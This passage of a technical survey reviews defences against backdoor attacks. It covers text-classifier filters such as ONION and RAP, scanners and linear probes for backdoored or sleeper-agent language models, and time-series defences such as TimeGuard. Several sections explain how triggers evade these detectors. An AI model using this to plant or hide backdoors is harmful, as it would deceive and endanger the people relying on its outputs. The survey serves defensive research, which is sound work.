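STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network whose trigger turned seven kinds of CIFAR-10 image into horses 98.2% of the time but had little effect on ships and trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered image with others, it can hide what the original picture showed, and the trigger may then stop working. The scores of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender without any triggered images wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Blending can also weaken a sample-specific trigger, because it changes the image the trigger was made for. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP also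 missed a backdoor built into the network's design, but the test used only 20 images.

### Defences for text classifiers

STRIP can't blend two words, so for text Gao and colleagues suggest replacing some words at random, in the hope that the trigger usually remains.

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, tries to delete the trigger before the classifier reads the text. It assumes that a trigger word makes a sentence less fluent. A separate language model (GPT-2, in the original version) measures the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text and the perplexity $p_i$ after deleting word $i$. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out, the word's suspicion score is

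$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

and a high score marks a likely trigger. Take the earlier example of a 20-word sentence in which "cf" raised perplexity from 50 to 80. Deleting "cf" brings it back to 50, so the score is 30. In the 200-word review, the same token would score only about 3, and deleting an unusual but innocent word might score as much.

ONION is weaker against triggers that consist of several ordinary words. Deleting "cousin" from "My cousin collects old maps" leaves a worse sentence, so perplexity may well rise, giving a negative score. ONION is even weaker against triggers made of sentence structure. In "While we waited for spoons, the soup went cold," no single word is out of place, and deleting any one leaves most of the structure intact. A biblical style is spread over the whole sentence, so deleting an odd word such as "lo" from "And lo, the soup waxed cold, while we tarried for spoons"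 doesn't make the sentence sound modern.

Experiments support this reasoning. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes ONION as effective against inserted text but not against structural triggers, and *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) gives the same explanation for why its own attack resists ONION. *Dual-Trigger* also tested a defence designed to remove structural triggers and found that it worked fairly well, so the claim in *Token Substitution* that no existing defence could handle them seems too strong.

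RAP, by Yang and colleagues (2021), tests how firmly the classifier holds to its prediction. The defender picks a rare word, such as "cf", and tunes it so that adding it to a clean text sharply lowers the probability of the predicted label. A backdoor's trigger should be strong enough to resist this. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes the resulting score, the change in the label's probability $P$:

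$$S(x) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x + \text{"cf"})$$

In an invented example, the added word might lower the probability from 95% to 60% for a clean review but only from 99% to 98% for a triggered one, and the small drop reveals the trigger. RAP works on the same principle as STRIP, but it adds one carefully chosen disturbance instead of many random ones. The trigger doesn't have to be an odd word, so in principle RAP could also detect triggers based on structure and style. However, RAP only works if the trigger dominates the prediction, so an attacker who accepts a less confident backdoor might evade it.

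### Finding backdoors in language models

Neural Cleanse tries every possible target label in turn, but a model that writes text has no fixed list of labels to try. The defender also cannot adjust a text trigger pixel by pixel, as with an image. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to avoid most of this search. Their 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then ranks these candidate triggers by how each one changes the model's output and its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token. The defender doesn't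 need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, or to train anything.

Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are hard for the scanner to detect because the code varies from one reply to the next, so there is no fixed output to look for. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with this backdoor. It mainly detects fixed triggers and offers no guarantee. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

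*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, with less encouraging results. It collected 512 short passages that the model wrote without a prompt, and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

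At that rate, 50,000 passages would contain about 100 related ones, so a defender who sampled that many might learn something. The test is also harder than the scanner's intended use, since a tone has no fixed string to memorise, and it covers only the sampling step, not the ranking of candidates. Still, it suggests the method will struggle with the language model equivalent of a style trigger.

A reconstructed trigger may not need to match the original exactly to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) planted backdoors that make models answer harmful requests, and found that substituting other words for the trigger also produced harmful answers. The trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Such a backdoor would be easier for a defender to find, because more inputs activate it, but a filter that blocks only the original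 word would not stop it. This doesn't hold for every backdoor, since the models that Souly and colleagues trained to switch to German rarely reacted to a similar but incorrect trigger.

Other researchers monitor a model's internal values while it runs, using simple classifiers called linear probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that predicted when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger, so a defender can detect the bad behaviour without finding the trigger. The paper warns that the result might not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

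*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the mechanism in more detail, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a near-perfect F1 score, but choosing them required prompts that contained the trigger, which makes the result less useful to a defender. Some features recognised the trigger without causing the change of language, while disabling others suppressed the change.

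### What these methods assume about the data

Most of the methods above depend on at least one of four assumptions. An attacker can deliberately break some of these assumptions, but others fail because of the type of data or the task. For instance, a forecasting model has no classes.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | Cases where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The output is one of several discrete classes | Spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, RAP | Generated text, forecasts |
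| The trigger is static, and for Neural Cleanse also small | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Microsoft's scanner | Sample-specific triggers, large patterns, a tone or style |
| Poisoned examples are separable from clean ones, by their features, their loss or the neurons they activate | Spectral signatures, ABL, fine-pruning | Clean-label poison with ordinary features, blended triggers, shared neurons |
| A separate model can judge whether an input is fluent | ONION | Structural triggers, and data for which no such model exists |

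## Defences for time series

A defender can use most image defences on time series classifiers with little change. On forecasting models, which have no classes, some of these defences need a substitute for the classes and others can't run.

### Defences for classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, set to remove 30% of the neurons, against TSBA and their simpler triggers. They also tested adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes. The table shows the average fall in attack success rate (ASR) across the 13 datasets, in percentage points.

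| Trigger | ASR before (%) | Fall, Neural Cleanse | Fall, fine-pruning | Fall, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment at the start | 52.2 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 52.1 |
| Mains noise | 74.5 | 33.2 | 65.9 | 71.6 |
| TSBA, data poisoning | 82.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| TSBA, training control | 99.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The table's starting figures are partly a guess, because Jiang and colleagues ran the defences on a network called FCN but measured the falls in attack success rate (ASR) from their main results, which don't include FCN. The falls appear to start from the TCN's ASR, so the table uses that.

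The defences almost eliminated attacks that used the fixed segment but hardly affected TSBA. Jiang and colleagues overstate two results. They write that the ASR of every simple trigger fell below 10%, but mains noise still had an ASR of about 41% after Neural Cleanse. They also write that TSBA's ASR stayed above 80%, but with data poisoning alone it fell to about 74% on average after ANP, and to about 64% on UWave.

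Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that works on every input, so it predictably missed triggers that cover the whole series and differ between inputs. It is harder to explain why TSBA survived the two pruning methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the network represents the trigger and the clean signal in much the same way, which leaves no separate neurons to remove. Another possibility is that TSBA is partly an evasion attack. Its generator learns to change a classifier's answer, so its triggers might fool even a classifier that has no backdoor, which pruning could not fix. Testing the triggers on an untampered classifier would show how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor.

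Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse against TSBA and FreqBack on three datasets and five classifiers, with a single target label. They found triggers on time series hard to reconstruct, so they relaxed the settings to accept candidate triggers that worked on only 90% of inputs and to flag any class with an anomaly index of at least 0.8.

| Attack | Backdoored classifiers | Right class flagged | Wrong class flagged | Nothing flagged |
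|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| FreqBack | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Even when Neural Cleanse flagged the right class, retraining often failed to remove the backdoor. The three FreqBack classifiers still had attack success rates of 100%, 93.3% and 68.7% after retraining. Only one of the four TSBA classifiers lost its backdoor completely, and its clean accuracy was then 56.4%, compared with 96.4% for an untampered network of the same type on the same dataset. Two of the three datasets have four classes, so the outlier test could compare each candidate trigger with only three others.

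Both teams were testing defences against their own attacks, and neither had designed a defence for time series. Huang and colleagues also put triggers in half of the training data, which they describe as an ideal scenario for the attacker. The TSBA researchers and a colleague later extended anti-backdoor learning (ABL) to time series classification with a method called E2ABL. Nguyen and colleagues say that E2ABL doesn't explicitly take the order of the readings into account.

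### Thirteen defences adapted to forecasting

Nguyen and colleagues ran a more independent test of several attacks on forecasting models. They took 13 defences designed for classifiers, changed them as little as possible and ran them on FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM. They left out methods that must try every possible label, such as Neural Cleanse. The attacks were BackTime, the Random and Manhattan baselines, and a version of FreqBack that learns one trigger for all inputs.

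Ten of the defences act before, during or after training. A good defence raises the attack error and keeps the clean error low. The table gives averages over the three models on the PEMS03 traffic data.

| Defence | Needs clean data | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, Random | Attack error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 17.6 | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | No | 18.7 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
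| TED | Yes | 18.6 | 20.1 | 14.0 |
| TED++ | Yes | 18.6 | 19.2 | 14.5 |
| IMS | Yes | 18.4 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| ABL | No | 18.8 | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| ESTI | Yes | 19.2 | 17.2 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 18.9 | 30.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 18.7 | 31.6 | 19.7 |
| NAD | Yes | 18.6 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| PDB | Yes | 19.0 | 54.7 | 22.4 |

Spectral signatures, TED and TED++ discard suspicious training examples. They search within each class, but forecasting data has no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues created artificial ones by clustering the windows. None of the three methods raised BackTime's attack error by much more than one vehicle.

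Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to defences that summarise a whole window when the attacker poisons only some of its channels. The attacker poisons about 107 of the 358 road sensors, so the unpoisoned sensors dominate the summary. IMS, which searches for input changes that expose a backdoor, has a similar problem because it spreads its search over every channel.

Discarding windows may also leave too few to train on. Based on how Nguyen and colleagues define the attack, the 3% poisoning rate seems to be the share of time steps at which an attack begins. If so, nearly every window could contain a false reading in at least one channel.

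ABL and ESTI select examples by their training loss. ABL works on images because the network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the training loss for FEDformer on the Weather dataset and found that the losses for poisoned and clean windows became similar within the first few passes. They suggest this happens partly because matching a curve is a different task from picking one label out of ten, and partly because overlapping windows that contain only part of an attack are hard to learn. BackTime may also contribute, because it poisons the time steps that are hardest to forecast.

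The last four defences in the table had some success, but they all need data the defender knows is clean. Fine-tuning used 5% of the training windows. NAD also fine-tunes the model while keeping its internal attention close to that of a cleaned copy.

In PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor by training the model to shift its forecast by a known amount whenever a chosen trigger is present. The defender then adds that trigger to every live input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. For their PDB results, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the length of the attacker's trigger. They say that PDB does much worse without this knowledge.

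The remaining three defences, STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, try to spot triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP blends each history with 100 clean ones and measures how much the forecasts vary. TeCo damages the input in several ways, such as adding noise or smoothing, and compares the effects. IBD-PSC rescales some of the model's internal signals and checks whether the forecast stays the same.

TeCo did best, with an average AUC of 0.551 against the Random and BackTime attacks, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its average across all four attacks was about 0.53. The defences are also slow. Two hundred forecasts on PEMS03 took 2.5 seconds without a defence, 10 seconds with IBD-PSC, 38 with TeCo and 278 with STRIP.

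IBD-PSC's average AUC was about 0.42, which is worse than random guessing (0.5). If the defender reversed its verdicts, the average would be about 0.58, which is higher than TeCo's. Triggered inputs in forecasting may therefore be less stable than clean ones, unlike in classification. But the effect isn't reliable. With FEDformer on PEMS03, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.627 against BackTime, so reversing its verdicts there would make it worse than guessing.

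### How TimeGuard chooses its training data

Nguyen and colleagues built their own defence, TimeGuard, to avoid these problems without any clean data. It decides separately for each channel which windows to trust. Let $m_{t,c}$ be 1 if the defender trusts the window at time $t$ in channel $c$, and 0 otherwise. The model then learns by minimising

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\;\ell\big(f_\theta^{(c)}(X_{t,h}),\; x^{(c)}_{t,f}\big)$$

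where $f_\theta^{(c)}$ is the forecast for channel $c$ and $x^{(c)}_{t,f}$ is that channel's future in the training data. The model still reads the full history, including any triggers in it. When the defender distrusts a channel's window, the model simply isn't trained to reproduce that channel's future, and it can keep learning from the other channels.

The defender fills the trusted pools as follows:

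1. Train a second model, the backcaster, for 10 passes to predict each window's history from its future. In each channel, select the 20% of windows with the lowest error.
2. In each channel, compare every window with the windows most similar to it. Select the 20% that resemble their neighbours least.
3. Trust only the windows selected in both steps, and train the forecasting model on them for 10 passes.
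4. Train for 90 more passes and choose the pools again at each pass, so that the trusted share grows steadily from 20% to 50%. To do this, shortlist the windows that least resemble their neighbours in the untrusted pool, then admit those with the lowest forecasting loss.

The starting pools can be very small. If the first two selections were unrelated, only 4% of the windows would be in both. In the fourth step, the defender shortlists 1.25 or 1.5 times as many windows as the pool needs. To fill a pool with 40% of the windows, for example, the defender might shortlist 60% and admit two thirds of those. Selecting windows by low loss alone would let poisoned ones back into the pool once the model had begun to learn them.

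The backcaster defence assumes that poisoned windows are harder to predict in reverse, because the attacker trains the model to predict the target pattern from the trigger but has no reason to make the trigger predictable from the pattern. This reasoning is doubtful for a static trigger, because the same readings then always precede the same pattern, and a backcaster could learn the link as easily as a forecasting model.

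### Why poisoned windows resemble each other

The second step depends on the attacker repeating themselves. Poisoned windows share a target pattern and have the same or similar triggers, so each one should have unusually close neighbours. TimeGuard measures this with a weighted correlation $r_\omega$ between windows $i$ and $j$ of the same channel. A window's score is its average distance from its $K$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal{N}_K(i)$, with $K$ set to 20 or 32:

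$$S_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_K(i)} \big(1-r_\omega(x_i,x_j)\big), \qquad \omega_\tau = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau-L_{\text{in}})^2}{2\cdot 2^2}\right)$$

The weight $\omega_\tau$ is highest where the history meets the future and drops off within a few steps. If the forecast begins right after the trigger, more than 95% of the weight falls on readings the attacker wrote, given BackTime's four-step trigger and seven-step pattern. Two such windows will look alike even if the rest of their traffic differs. On Weather, Nguyen and colleagues found that, in the poisoned channels, poisoned windows had much closer neighbours than clean ones did.

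A theorem about a simplified model supports the idea. In this model, a forecast is a weighted average of the futures in the training data, with more weight on those whose histories are more similar to the input. The theorem assumes that the clean futures lie within a fixed distance of the target pattern, and that similar triggered histories have similar targets. It gives an upper limit on how far the forecast for a triggered history can be from the target. The limit is lower when there are more poisoned histories, when they lie closer to the triggered one and when the clean histories lie further away.

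The theorem shows that a tight cluster of poisoned windows is enough for a successful attack on such a model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful attacks tend to produce tight clusters, but this doesn't follow from an upper limit, since an attack with scattered windows might succeed too. Neural networks also don't forecast by averaging in this way, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

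Clean data can also cluster. Solar panels produce nothing every night, so a defence that favours unusual windows would treat many ordinary ones as suspect. An attacker might also imitate common patterns. The Manhattan attack does something like this by copying real readings for its trigger, but TimeGuard still raised the attack's error from 20.3 to 97.4 on PEMS03 and from 38.9 to 101.5 on Weather.

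### TimeGuard's results and rating

A defence that ruins the model's forecasts will also raise the attack error, so Nguyen and colleagues combine both errors in one rating, the forecasting defence effectiveness rating (FDER). Let $A_0$ and $C_0$ be the attack and clean errors of the backdoored model without a defence, and $A$ and $C$ the errors with it. Then

$$\text{FDER} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1+\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{A_0}{A}\right)-\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right]$$

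A defence that changes neither error has a rating of 0.5. Against BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the attack error from 14.201 to 39.303, so the first bracket is $1-14.201/39.303 = 0.639$. The clean error rose from 17.607 to 18.048, so the second bracket is 0.024. The rating is therefore $(1+0.639-0.024)/2$, or about 0.81.

The next table gives averages over the three forecasting models.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Attack error, no defence | Attack error, PDB | Attack error, TimeGuard | FDER, TimeGuard |
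|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 17.63 | 17.93 | 17.77 | 54.69 | 104.68 | 0.868 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 17.61 | 18.05 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 39.30 | 0.808 |
| Weather | Random | 11.21 | 10.59 | 14.99 | 91.24 | 177.58 | 0.942 |
| Weather | BackTime | 10.77 | 10.72 | 15.91 | 56.44 | 66.53 | 0.874 |
| ETTm1 | Random | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 2.97 | 6.48 | 0.881 |
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 0.652 |

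TimeGuard had a higher average attack error than PDB in every row, and it needs no clean data. It also raised the attack error of the adapted FreqBack on PEMS03 from 14.7 to 57.8. Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual, but forecasting was no slower.

Nguyen and colleagues write that TimeGuard keeps clean error within 5% of the undefended model's, but PEMS03 is the only dataset where this holds for all four attacks. Clean error rose by about 7% on Weather under the adapted FreqBack, and on ETTm1 it rose by 14% under BackTime and 18% under the adapted FreqBack. TimeGuard was also barely better than PDB against BackTime on ETTm1.

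Fine-tuning worked better than TimeGuard in some cases that the averages don't show. For FEDformer on Weather, BackTime's attack error was 69.5 after fine-tuning and 43.2 with TimeGuard, and clean error was 9.5 and 10.1. Fine-tuning also did better on both measures for FEDformer on ETTm1. For SimpleTM on Weather, however, attack error was only 17.0 after fine-tuning, compared with 69.4 with TimeGuard. A defender with some clean data may therefore not need TimeGuard if their model is FEDformer, but they would have to find out which kind of model they have.

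### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of TimeGuard one at a time on PEMS03.

| Version | Clean error, BackTime | Attack error, Random | Attack error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Full TimeGuard | 18.0 | 104.7 | 39.3 |
| Whole windows instead of channels | 19.1 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| No backcasting | 18.6 | 104.4 | 39.6 |
| No neighbour test at the start | 18.4 | 104.5 | 38.3 |
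| Neither test at the start | 18.3 | 91.8 | 38.6 |
| Pool grown by loss alone | 20.1 | 76.4 | 22.9 |

TimeGuard fails completely if it selects whole windows instead of individual channels. This test changes only the unit of selection, so it is the best evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of why the other filters failed. TimeGuard kept a rating of 0.748 even when the attacker poisoned every channel, so selecting channel by channel doesn't depend on most channels being clean.

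In Nguyen and colleagues' results, BackTime's attack error fell by less than one vehicle without either test for the starting pools, which doesn't support their description of both tests as critical. The neighbour test matters much more later, when the pools grow. If the defender then admits windows by loss alone, BackTime's attack error drops to 22.9 and clean error rises too.

### Far from the target, but how close to the truth?

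A forecast with a high attack error is far from the attacker's curve but may still be wrong. A traffic operator wants a defended model to ignore the trigger and predict the real traffic, and FDER doesn't measure whether it does.

For example, TimeGuard's attack error of 104.7 under the Random attack is an average of 173.7 for SimpleTM, 100.4 for FEDformer and about 40 for TimesNet. If all three models faced the same target pattern at the same time steps, then by the triangle inequality, the errors of SimpleTM and TimesNet against the true traffic must add up to at least 134 vehicles. At least one of these two models was therefore wrong by about 67 vehicles or more on average, although both had clean errors below 20.

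In Lin and colleagues' tests on PEMS03 with the same cone-shaped pattern, models without a backdoor had an average attack error of 35.6. The comparison is rough because those tests used slightly different models and left out the trigger. TimeGuard's attack error of 39.3 against BackTime is close to this baseline, as one would hope if the model had gone back to normal. Its error of 104.7 against Random is nearly three times the baseline, yet the Random result has the better FDER, at 0.868 compared with 0.808.

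The same comparison suggests that some of the backdoor survives on ETTm1. The attack error was 2.58 for untampered models but only 1.44 with TimeGuard against BackTime.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model that is simply wrong will also have a high error on clean inputs. Checking that error would catch a model that forecasts badly in general, but not one that is accurate until a trigger appears and then produces nonsense. An attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic might be satisfied with nonsense. Measuring the error between the model's forecasts on triggered inputs and the true future values would reveal this failure, and a defender could compare the result with that of an untampered model.

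### Attackers who know the defence

Nguyen and colleagues also designed an attack to get past TimeGuard. They changed BackTime so that its poisoned windows were easier to predict in reverse, and penalised triggers that made those windows resemble each other. The table gives averages over the three models on PEMS03.

| Attack | Defence | Clean error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
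| BackTime | TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Adapted BackTime | None | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| Adapted BackTime | TimeGuard | 18.4 | 30.6 |
| Adapted BackTime | TimeGuard, pool grown by loss alone | 20.9 | 19.0 |

Without a defence, the adapted attack was slightly weaker, which fits the idea that attackers benefit from clusters. Its error was about one vehicle higher than the original attack's. When the victim used TimeGuard, the adaptation lowered the attack error by almost nine vehicles, but the defence still doubled the adapted attack's error.

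This is one attempt on one dataset, reported in the paper that proposes the defence. The adapted attacker still used a fixed target pattern right after the trigger, where TimeGuard's weights are highest. An attacker could instead delay the pattern, as in TDBA. With a delay of five steps, only about half of the weight in the window whose forecast begins right after the trigger would fall on false readings. Using several target patterns might scatter the windows further, although the model would then have fewer examples of each pattern to learn from.

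### Defending a finished forecasting model

TimeGuard works by controlling the training, so it can't help someone who buys a trained model, which is what the attacker supplies in BadTime. The buyer can still try fine-tuning or fine-pruning the model if they have clean data.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a competition on forecasting models for space operations, in which entrants try to detect and reconstruct static triggers in backdoored models. Entrants receive clean data and clean models with the same architecture as the backdoored ones. A buyer who had both could often use the clean model instead of the suspect one.
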